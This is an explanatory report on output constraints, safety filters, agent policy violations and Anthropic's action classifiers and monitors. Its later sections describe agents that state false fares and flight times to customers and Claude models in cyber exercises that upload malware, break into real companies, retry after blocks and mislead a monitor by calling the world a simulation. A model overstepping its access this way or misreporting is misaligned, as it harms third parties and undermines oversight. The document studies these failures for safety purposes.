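Redrawing also gives the filter more chances to miss a harmful response, as an agent's repeated attempts at a gate do. Suppose that 99% of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, and that the filter misses 5% of those but passes every harmless response. About 6% of responses then pass, and about 83% of those are harmful. A system that redraws until a response passes would therefore release a harmful one about 83% of the time, compared with about 5% for a system that refuses after one failed attempt. Developers should cap the number of attempts, particularly for prompts that fail repeatedly.

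### The exact rule for each step

A path constraint can produce the same distribution without discarding anything, if it knows enough about the future. Let V(x_1, …, x_t) be the *chance of safe completion*, the probability that the model, continuing from this prefix, ends with an acceptable output. By Bayes' rule, the next token in the target distribution has probability

p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, acceptable) = p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) · V(x_1, …, x_t) / V(x_1, …, x_{t−1})

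The system multiplies each token's usual probability by the chance of an acceptable ending after that token, divided by the chance before it. A token that doubles this chance becomes twice as likely, and a token that makes an acceptable ending impossible gets probability zero.

Multiplying these factors over a whole output shows that the rule is exact. Every V except the first and last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The last V is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, and the first is Z, the chance of an acceptable output before the model has written anything. The product is therefore p(x)/Z for every acceptable output x, which is the model's probability of x given that the output is acceptable.

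Computing V is hard because it requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token continuations. Loula and colleagues call V the "expected future potential" and note that computing it exactly is typically intractable. All practical methods replace it with something easier to compute.

### Removing only the illegal tokens

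The most common replacement, *locally constrained decoding*, removes the tokens that would immediately break a rule and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), companies use constrained decoding widely, for example in OpenAI's programming interface. Its usual purpose is to make a model's output follow a format that other programs can read, such as JSON.

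This method amounts to using the exact rule with V set to 1 for every token it allows and 0 for every token it removes, so a token after which 99% of continuations are acceptable gets no advantage over one after which only 1% are.

Suppose that a response can begin with token A or token B. Both are legal, but they lead to very different places.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
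| Chance of safe completion | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share under the exact rule | 9% | 91% |
| Share under local masking | 90% | 10% |

The acceptance probability is 0.009 + 0.09 = 0.099, so redrawing takes about ten attempts on average, and 9% of the acceptable responses it finds begin with A. Local masking removes neither token, so its responses begin with A 90% of the time. After A, it has to keep removing the tokens the model would normally write next, to force the model into the 1% of continuations that are acceptable. The response may obey the rule, but nine times out of ten it begins in a way that the model's own acceptable responses rarely do.

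Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) give a text example of such a trap in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. The rule is that no word may have more than five letters, and the model has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every step so far has followed the rule, but completing the word "mortgage" would break it.

The distortion also occurs without traps. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The three legal sequences, 001, 010 and 100, should each appear a third of the time. Local masking produces 100 half the time, because the first digit is 1 half the time and the rule then forces the other two to be 0.

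Local masking can also fail to produce a legal output. A model writing JSON may keep opening brackets, each of which is legal, and reach its length limit before closing them.

A gate that rejects an agent's illegal tool calls and prompts it for others works in much the same way. If the agent has chosen a plan that can rarely succeed within the rules, the gate blocks one call after another but doesn't lead the agent back to the better plan. Unlike a masked language model, though, the agent can see the refusals and may reconsider.

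### Correcting the distortion

*Sequential Monte Carlo* corrects local masking by developing several candidate outputs in parallel. Loula and colleagues apply it to language models as follows:

1. Extend each candidate by one token, using local masking.
2. Multiply the candidate's weight by the total probability that the model had given to the legal tokens at this step. A low number means that masking had to overrule the model.
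3. When the weights become very uneven, draw a new set of candidates from the old one in proportion to weight, so that promising candidates get copied and others disappear.

Suppose that in the A/B example, the second token determines whether the response is acceptable. Of ten candidates, typically nine would begin with A and one with B. After the second token, each A candidate has a weight of 0.01 and the B candidate has a weight of 0.9. The A candidates then hold 0.09/0.99, or 9%, of the total weight, which matches the target distribution. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten candidates begins with B, and then reweighting cannot give B any share. The method approaches the target distribution only as the number of candidates grows.

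The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-finished program. In tests with ten candidates, correcting the weights without these checks raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, but did not improve accuracy on a task in which the model had to write down a planner's goal. Adding the slow checks and redrawing candidates raised accuracy to 62.0% on the queries and from 8.6% to 41.9% on the planning goals. Most of the improvement thus came from better checks. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias from local masking may be milder in formal languages like these than in ordinary prose.

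The slow checks rarely add more than about 30 milliseconds per token. On three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as a version that used ten times as many candidates but applied the weights only to finished outputs. Acting on low weights before outputs are finished can therefore save a lot of computation.

Local masking itself is slow if the program has to test each of 100,000 tokens against a complicated rule. Lipkin and colleagues' *adaptive weighted rejection sampling* avoids this by testing only tokens that the model actually proposes:

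1. Draw a token from the model. If it is illegal, remove it from the vocabulary for this step and draw again, until a legal token appears. This is the token that the system uses.
2. Keep drawing, without the tokens removed so far, until another legal token appears.
3. Estimate the total probability of the legal tokens as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where ψ is the combined probability of the tokens rejected in the first round and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

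If the model first proposes an illegal token with probability 0.3 and then two legal ones, the estimate is 0.7/2 = 0.35. Single estimates are rough but right on average, which is all sequential Monte Carlo requires. The method typically tests two or three tokens per step. In a pattern-matching task, drawing tokens this way without the weights took 0.13 seconds per output, versus 6.91 seconds for testing the whole vocabulary.

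Lipkin and colleagues also compared their method with an endpoint filter that generated ten complete outputs and threw away the invalid ones.

| Task | No constraint | Local constraint only | Ten finished outputs, filtered | Five weighted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| JSON documents | 68% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| Planning goals | 3% | 18% | 21% | 53% |
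| Pattern matching | 57% | 99% | 78% | 99% |

The endpoint filter almost matched the stepwise method on database queries and took about half as long. It did much worse on planning goals, where the unconstrained model was right only 3% of the time and ten attempts often produced nothing useful. This fits the 1/Z rule. The stepwise method had one unfair advantage on planning goals, because its check simulates a correct plan and so reveals a good deal about the right answer.

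Dang and colleagues improve the masking instead. Their rules are automata, like the two-state one for the refund agent. The software works backwards from the last permitted token, marking at each position the states from which the output can still end legally within the token limit. It then removes every token that leads to an unmarked state, so the model can't reach the limit with its brackets still open. On function calls in JSON, local masking with 16 candidates produced a legal output 95.4% of the time, while this look-ahead mask always did. The look-ahead mask increased the time per token by 10% over unconstrained generation, and local masking increased it by 8%.

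The mask still doesn't account for how *likely* a legal ending is. To estimate that, Dang and colleagues train a *hidden Markov model* to imitate the language model. This much simpler model moves between a fixed number of internal states and chooses each token according to its current state. Because of this simplicity, the same backward pass can compute the simpler model's chance of a legal completion, using probabilities instead of marks. They use this chance in place of the language model's own V.

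The gains were modest. With 16 candidates, accuracy on the JSON function calls rose from 69.7% under local masking to 71.6%. On database queries with eight candidates, accuracy was 67.2% with local masking, 69.0% with the look-ahead mask and 69.1% with the hidden Markov model added, so the look-ahead mask alone provided nearly all of the benefit. With a single candidate, the hidden Markov model lowered accuracy on the queries from 59.8% to 56.2%, because there was no second candidate to correct its errors. It also made generation three to ten times slower.

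### Filtering by the chance of safe completion

An automaton can't recognise harmful advice, so a chat system has to learn V from examples. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that reads the language model's internal activations and estimates the chance that the finished response will be safe. The system then samples only tokens whose estimate is at least a threshold c, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

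In practice, the system draws a batch of candidate tokens and uses the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate, so an unsafe response remains possible.

This doesn't produce the target distribution. In the A/B example, the exact rule gives A 9%, while a threshold of 0.05 removes A and a threshold of 0.005 keeps it at 90%. Einbinder and colleagues instead aim to leave the model alone as long as its prospects are good enough. Earlier methods adjust every token's probability according to its estimated safety, so they also alter many responses that would have been fine.

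The threshold comes with a bound on false interventions. Let p be the chance that the model's response to a prompt is safe. Among responses that would have ended safely, the share for which V ever drops below c is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

The proof uses the exact stepwise rule, which gives each token the probability it has among runs that end safely. Under those probabilities, the odds against safety, (1 − V)/V, stay the same on average from one step to the next. Ville's inequality, which also bounds the chance of false alarms over many checks, then limits the chance that these odds ever rise far above their starting value, however long the response is.

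If a prompt has a 95% chance of a safe response, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 5% of the safe responses. This bound can be loose. In the A/B example with c = 0.05, the bound is 48% of safe responses, but only 9% of safe responses begin with the forbidden A.

The bound requires the exact V and can fail with a learned estimate. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the threshold from a separate set of safe responses, so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share α of them. In their tests, the measured share stayed close to α.

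They tried the method on open models with about four to eight billion parameters. In one comparison, the results were as follows.

| Prompt collection | Harmless responses, model alone | Harmless responses, with filter | Target share of safe responses disturbed (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |

At these settings, the filter often alters safe responses. Replacing a single token counts as an alteration, so many of the altered responses may still have been close to the originals, and across the wider tests the filtered responses resembled the model's own more than those of rival methods did. But the table doesn't show that a filter can remove most of the harm while rarely altering safe responses. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, also labelled the training examples and judged the results, so the tests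 would miss any kind of harm that it fails to recognise.

Rejection sampling, which redraws the whole response until one is acceptable, would be a strong alternative here. For a prompt with an 84% chance of a harmless response, it takes about 1.2 attempts on average and, if the judge is right, samples exactly from the target distribution. Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with other ways of steering during generation, but not with rejection sampling. The stepwise filter is easier to justify when the user reads the response as the model writes it, or when acceptable responses are rare.

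### Constraining a picture that is still mostly noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so its early states break almost any rule about the finished picture. If a window must appear in a certain place, for example, no state satisfies that rule until late in the run. *Flow models* have the same problem, since they also turn noise into data gradually, though often without adding fresh noise along the way.

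One response is to enforce the final rule anyway. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, move each intermediate state to the nearest point that satisfies the rule, an operation called *projection*:

P(x) = the y that minimises ‖x − y‖² among all permitted y

One argument for constraining each step is that correcting only the finished sample can pull it far from anything the model is likely to generate. Projecting the sample onto the constraints at every step lets the model adapt the rest of it to each correction.

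Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, object that early projections disrupt the picture's overall structure and late ones overwrite its details. In their method, the permitted region starts wide enough to contain the initial noise and shrinks to the real requirement by the end:

1. Write the requirement as a function h, where h(x) ≥ 0 means that x satisfies it.
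2. Measure how far the initial noise falls short, and call this ε₀, with a small margin added.
3. As time t runs down from T to 0, allow a shortfall of ε₀ · t/T.
4. At each step, compute the model's own update. If it would approach the edge of the permitted region too quickly, add the smallest push that prevents this.

If the noise falls short by 16, the sample may fall short by 8 halfway through and by nothing at the end.

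To state the rule in step 4, let H_k be h plus the allowed shortfall with k steps to go, so that the sample is inside the region when H_k ≥ 0. The condition is

H_{k−1} ≥ (1 − αΔt) · H_k

where Δt is the length of a step and α is a constant with αΔt ≤ 1. (This α has nothing to do with the false-intervention rate above.) The sample starts inside the region, and the condition keeps it there at every step. At the end, the allowed shortfall is zero, so the finished sample satisfies the original requirement.

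Gadginmath and colleagues also bound how far the pushes move the model's outputs away from their usual distribution. With u_k as the push at step k and g_k as the noise level, the KL divergence is at most

½ · E[Σ ‖u_k‖² Δt / g_k²]

When the noise level is ten times higher, a correction of the same size adds only a hundredth as much to this bound, so it is better to correct early, before the model has settled on details. The method minimises each step's contribution separately and doesn't plan ahead, so it may not reach the minimum of −ln Z, and its outputs don't in general follow the target distribution.

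Gadginmath and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of output:

- **Physics.** A model generated paths of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Without constraints, its paths had the familiar butterfly shape but were the wrong paths. The constrained ones closely followed the true solution, and almost all the correction came early in the run.
- **Bedrooms.** An image model had to include a given picture of a window at a fixed position. The added computation was about 13%. A standard measure of diversity in the rest of the image fell by about 10%, which the researchers attribute to all the rooms having to suit the same window.
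- **Robot movements.** A robot arm had to push a block without jerky motions. The unconstrained model exceeded the limit on jerkiness an average of 14 times per episode, and the constrained one never did in 100 episodes. Both did equally well at the task. Generating a plan took 63 milliseconds instead of 47.

In another test, the lower third of a bedroom image had to be dark. A projection method put what looked like black tape across the picture, while the shrinking-region method produced dark furniture. These results illustrate the difference, but they come from a few example images.

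### What "100% constraint satisfaction" covers

Gadginmath and colleagues report that every finished sample in their experiments met its constraint. Their proof covers the exact condition, but their software uses a straight-line approximation of h at each step, and they don't bound the errors that can build up over a run. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the same 100% rate outside these experiments.

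The method also applies only to requirements that can be written as a smooth mathematical function of the thing being generated, such as pixel colours, deviations from an equation of motion or the average curvature of a path. "No violence" isn't such a requirement. When the researchers used neural classifiers in place of the function h, several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images a high safety score, so the condition already seemed to hold and the method did nothing.

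Many current systems generate a compressed version of the image and then convert it to pixels. This creates a further problem because the method can constrain the compressed version, but the conversion introduces errors. In a preliminary test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method steered images towards the requirement, but they did not meet it exactly.

Yang and colleagues' *CSF*, the filter for humanoid robots, deals with a rule that has no obvious formula, such as "don't hit people". It doesn't apply the rule to the noisy state. At every step, a diffusion sampler can estimate the finished result by subtracting all the noise it predicts:

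x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, and ᾱ_t measures the noise level, as before. The filter corrects this estimate, and the sampler continues from the corrected version.

To decide what counts as unsafe, the filter has the generator itself produce one motion that breaks the rule and a harmless alternative. Let d be the difference between them, unsafe minus safe. The margin of the current estimate is

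m = −⟨x̂₀ − x_safe, d⟩ / ‖d‖

which is negative when the estimate lies on the unsafe side of the harmless motion. If it lies 3 units towards the unsafe motion, the smallest correction moves it back by 3 units and changes nothing else. For some generators, the filter also pulls the estimate part of the way towards the harmless motion. The rule applies only if the command or the robot's camera indicates that a person is at risk, so the robot may still punch a wall when nobody is there.

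Yang and colleagues generated 2,688 clips with four motion generators, using the filter for half of the clips. They counted bursts of fast movement with outstretched limbs as dangerous, a measure that doesn't depend on the filter's margin. The filter cut these bursts to a tenth of their unfiltered rate for three generators and to a fifth for the fourth. This is a large improvement, but well short of the 100% for requirements with an exact formula.

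For three of the generators, the filter added at most 19% to the running time after a setup of less than a second. For the fourth, generating a four-second motion took 7.6 seconds instead of 1.6, because the system had to produce new reference motions throughout the run.

Yang and colleagues also report that the filter preserved 88% to 100% of harmless motions. However, they count a motion as preserved if the filter moved it closer to the chosen safe alternative, even if the change was large. On a separate scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the robot stands still, the filter's effect on harmless motions ranged from 0.21 for the best generator to 0.64 for the worst.

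## What a correct final state can hide in agents

An endpoint filter lets an agent choose its own steps, so it avoids the side effects of stepwise constraints. But if it checks only the final database, it misses breaches such as a refund that the agent paid before the identity check. Two studies from 2026 measured how often runs with a correct outcome included a violation, and Anthropic has published error rates for a classifier that evaluates actions before they happen.

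### Violations behind a correct outcome

Both studies use versions of τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks for agents. The agent gets a written company policy and tools that read or change a database, and a language model plays the customer. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent must refuse. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), a run on the second version, τ²-bench, succeeds if the final database is correct and certain statements about the run are true, for instance that the agent didn't cancel a particular booking.

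Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then acted as judge. It read each transcript together with the policy and the expected answer, and checked whether the agent

- followed the policy in its actions,
- described the policy correctly,
- reported data from its tools correctly,
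- did what it said it was doing,
- respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

The paper calls a run a *corrupt success* if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of these six checks. Between 27% and 78% of passing runs were corrupt.

| Model and domain | Success rate on the benchmark | Success rate with all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
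|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A company choosing between Kimi and Mistral for retail would pick Mistral based on the benchmark's own score, but Mistral does worse than Kimi once the six checks count. GPT-5 also looks less reliable under the checks. It succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the checks.

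### Wrong actions and wrong statements

The word "violation" covers very different errors here. Cao and colleagues sorted by hand the errors in all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain. One run can appear in several rows.

| Error | GPT-5 (32 runs) | Kimi (36 runs) | Mistral (63 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action or decision against the policy | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| False statement about the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 |
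| False statement about data | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Promise not kept, or a wish or question ignored | 11 | 2 | 20 |

Of these 178 errors, 95 were false statements and 50 were actions or decisions that violated the policy. These violations occurred in about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 28% of Mistral's. They include offers the agent made but never carried out, such as a change of destination that the airline doesn't allow.

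False statements can still harm customers. In one run, Kimi rebooked a customer onto the right flights but told him the second one left at 5 p.m., when the airline's system showed 11 p.m. The database was correct, but the customer would have waited six hours at the airport. In another run, a customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral charged $209.

A gate on tool calls would miss the wrong departure time, because the error was in a message and the rebooking was correct. To catch it, the airline would have to check messages against the data the agent had retrieved. A gate can catch a false statement only when the agent puts it into a tool call. This happened when a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The benchmark gave full marks because nothing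 in the database had changed, but the colleague might well have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

### How far to trust these rates

GPT-5's judgments are open to doubt, particularly those of its own runs. The manual review confirmed 124 of the 131 corrupt successes, or about 95%, and the confirmation rate was nearly the same for all three agents. Removing the unconfirmed cases would lower GPT-5's airline rate only from 27% to 25%. However, the reviewers checked only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so if it missed violations in other runs, the true rates are higher.

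A bigger uncertainty is how much each violation matters. The six checks are pass or fail, so telling a customer that a ticket "cannot be modified" without mentioning an exception for cabin upgrades disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would probably lower the rates considerably.

The benchmark itself also had flaws. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused that and two other forbidden requests, then offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. She agreed, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to make the booking. The run received full marks. It would have received zero if the agent had made the booking, because the benchmark's expected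 final state was an unchanged database. A check of the final state can therefore reject good work as well as accept bad work when whoever wrote the expected answer didn't think of every legitimate outcome.

Checking the final state does catch some breaches. *NOMOS* (2026), which puts a gate before each tool call, notes that forbidden cancellations and changes in the airline tasks usually leave the database wrong, so the benchmark already counts them as failures. With the gate, the agent could replan after a refusal and succeeded more consistently. The ratio of its chance of succeeding five times in a row to its chance of succeeding once rose from 0.51 to 0.67. In the retail tasks, the gate slightly lowered success rates, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because the final check already filters out the breaches it can detect, corrupt successes consist largely of errors that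 don't affect the database.

### Serious breaches and formal ones

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then, in further calls, to check the finished trace against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

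Most of the violations were trivial. The instructions told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule 449 times, out of 723 violations across its runs. Doing so could affect the software that processes the messages, but it doesn't harm the customer. Nor do the seven subjective comments Claude made, such as telling a customer that her travel plans now made more sense.

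Other violations are harder to classify. Claude did sums itself 11 times instead of using the required calculator. In the paper's example, $248 + $259 = $507, the answer was right, but doing sums this way will eventually produce a wrong refund. Claude also failed 30 times to check that a change had gone through, which is serious only if the change, such as a cancellation, failed without an error message. The rule an agent is accused of breaking may not even be the company's. In the paper's main example, AgentPex had a language model predict a sensible plan for the task, then marked the agent down for skipping a step of that plan.

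In the clearest serious breach, o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying the customers' identities. Neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did this. The three models had similar outcome scores, so a shop that compared only those scores would have had no reason to avoid o4-mini for tasks that depend on an identity check.

The 83% therefore measures how often an agent departs from its instructions in any way, and is weak evidence of how dangerous those departures are. These counts of serious and formal breaches cover all runs, including failed ones, so they don't show how common serious breaches are among successful runs. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that one mistake can count twice when the extracted rules overlap. They spot-checked 13 of the tool's flags and found them all justified, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

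Other work confirms that violations are common on such tasks, at least for small models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs on a later version of the benchmark because the benchmark's scoring didn't establish whether agents had complied with every policy. It found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These counts again include failed runs as well as successful ones.

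### What a log shows afterwards

Both studies used complete transcripts read after the runs had ended, so their results don't show that someone has to check each action before it happens. An auditor who reads the log the next morning also gets the better evidence that comes from seeing the agent's steps. Earlier checks are necessary only to stop an action before it happens.

Some violations can be fixed even if they are caught the next morning. An airline that audits its logs daily can still tell a customer that his flight next week leaves at 11 p.m. The audit can also use a slow tool such as AgentPex, which takes over two minutes per trace but costs only about two cents.

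A judge with the whole log can still miss violations in it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a language model judge received full transcripts with every tool call, along with the grading program's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found by comparing tool calls with fixed rules. Adding the servers' own records recovered none of the 12 and produced two more false alarms. The judge sometimes excused the agent's behavior. If the GPT-5 judge in *Beyond Task Completion* had a similar weakness, it would also have missed violations.

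Fixed rules can also produce wrong labels. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited old τ-bench logs and found that its labelling program had matched tool calls to results by an ID that most runs used more than once. The program therefore paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers later corrected the labels.

Checking the path can't replace checking the final state either. At a threshold of 65 out of 100, AgentPex's score for following the rules on responses flagged only 48% of the runs that had failed on outcome, partly because a conversation doesn't always reveal that the database is wrong. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests the extreme case, in which an agent submits a permitted database command and a hidden automatic rule inside the database changes something else as well. Only the result reveals the problem, as with the harmless-looking helper command that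 changed a configuration file.

### A classifier in front of the action

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and that people who see too many stop paying attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user.

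Tools that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do changes to files inside the user's project, which the user can usually review and reverse later. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent finds a job with a similar name on a shared computer and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the job may belong to somebody else.

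The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and a malicious web page can't give it instructions. However, the classifier sometimes lacks a relevant fact. In the example, it can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far.

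The check has two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

| Test | Sample size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

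An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The 52 examples come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the company flagged it afterwards. The second stage removes about 19 of every 20 false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

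With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, 100 checked actions have a 33% chance of producing at least one false alarm. This would be intolerable if every false alarm ended the run, as a flag does in many chat filters. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide, or the run ends if nobody is available.

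### Newer figures for auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the decision, mostly comparisons of the classifier with human approval.

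In the largest test, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, during which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point compared with auto mode alone.

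The testers knew the environment wasn't their own and had little to lose, so people protecting their own work might do better. Auto mode's 11% miss rate doesn't replace the earlier 17%, because obviously dangerous commands should be easier to recognise than an agent's well-meant but overeager actions. Anthropic gives no newer miss rate for real overeager actions and no newer false-alarm rate.

Anthropic does report progress on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real programming sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a destination for code was public or private, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

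Data from ordinary use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when a mistake could damage important live systems.

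### Harm on the way to an assigned goal

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes four cases in which the damage came entirely from the steps the models took. Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information, called the "flag". They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

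Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public collection that programmers worldwide use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its practice target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 damaged its own target, tried unsuccessfully to abandon the task, and then entered other people's systems.

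Anthropic found that the models had pursued only the exercises they were given. Opus 4.7 didn't find the flag, so if only that had been checked, its run would have looked like any other failed attempt.

The logs contained evidence of the intrusions, but it took a long time to surface. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Reading the logs helped it notify the people affected and study what had gone wrong, but the intrusions were already over.

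Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have reacted to the first three incidents. Auto mode checks each action before it runs, while the offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, normally with the model's reasoning included.

| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed |
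| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had written about the harm |

Even with a block rate of 66%, auto mode might not have prevented the harm, since one permitted upload can be enough. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action and was blocked again. Anthropic believes that auto mode would have stopped both, partly because repeated blocks bring in a person. It is less confident about the internal model, because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

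The offline results are mixed on whether a monitor should read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. With the internal model, the reasoning revealed the harm. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor, as auto mode does, would have helped with Mythos 5 but made the internal model's harm harder to detect.

Anthropic's classifiers against misuse for cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs, but they would have blocked the exercise itself almost as soon as they processed the instructions. When Anthropic tested them on the actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, many of them before the model had reached the internet. A command that is legitimate against a practice target can be a crime against a company, so a useful gate has to take into account which systems the agent is allowed to access.

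The instructions for these exercises hadn't specified that. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run, the model went on to interact with the real company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

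Cutting off the internet would not have required judging individual actions, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. But a task that needs outside access can't be isolated this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test, where AISI had deliberately left the internet on, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

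## Harms that no single step or run reveals

The intrusions in Anthropic's tests were logged actions that a gate could have blocked. If an agent never confirms a refund, there is no such action to find or block, and a check on that run usually catches the omission late. A check on one run can't detect that an agent refuses one group of customers more often than another, because each log may look fine by itself.

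### Things left undone

On at least one benchmark, agents break procedures mostly by skipping steps. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) generated 285 tasks from written manuals for jobs such as ordering hardware and handling airline bookings. Six models attempted each task five times, and software compared their tool calls with rules derived from the manual. The agent never made a required call in 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, made a forbidden call in 20%, and made calls in the wrong order in 2%. These shares depend partly on how many checks of each type the benchmark contains.

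A gate could catch many of these omissions, because the calls that agents skipped most often were lookups that should have come before a change. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item on an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, which revealed this, and left the order alone in all five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order, immediately tried to change it, and failed every time.

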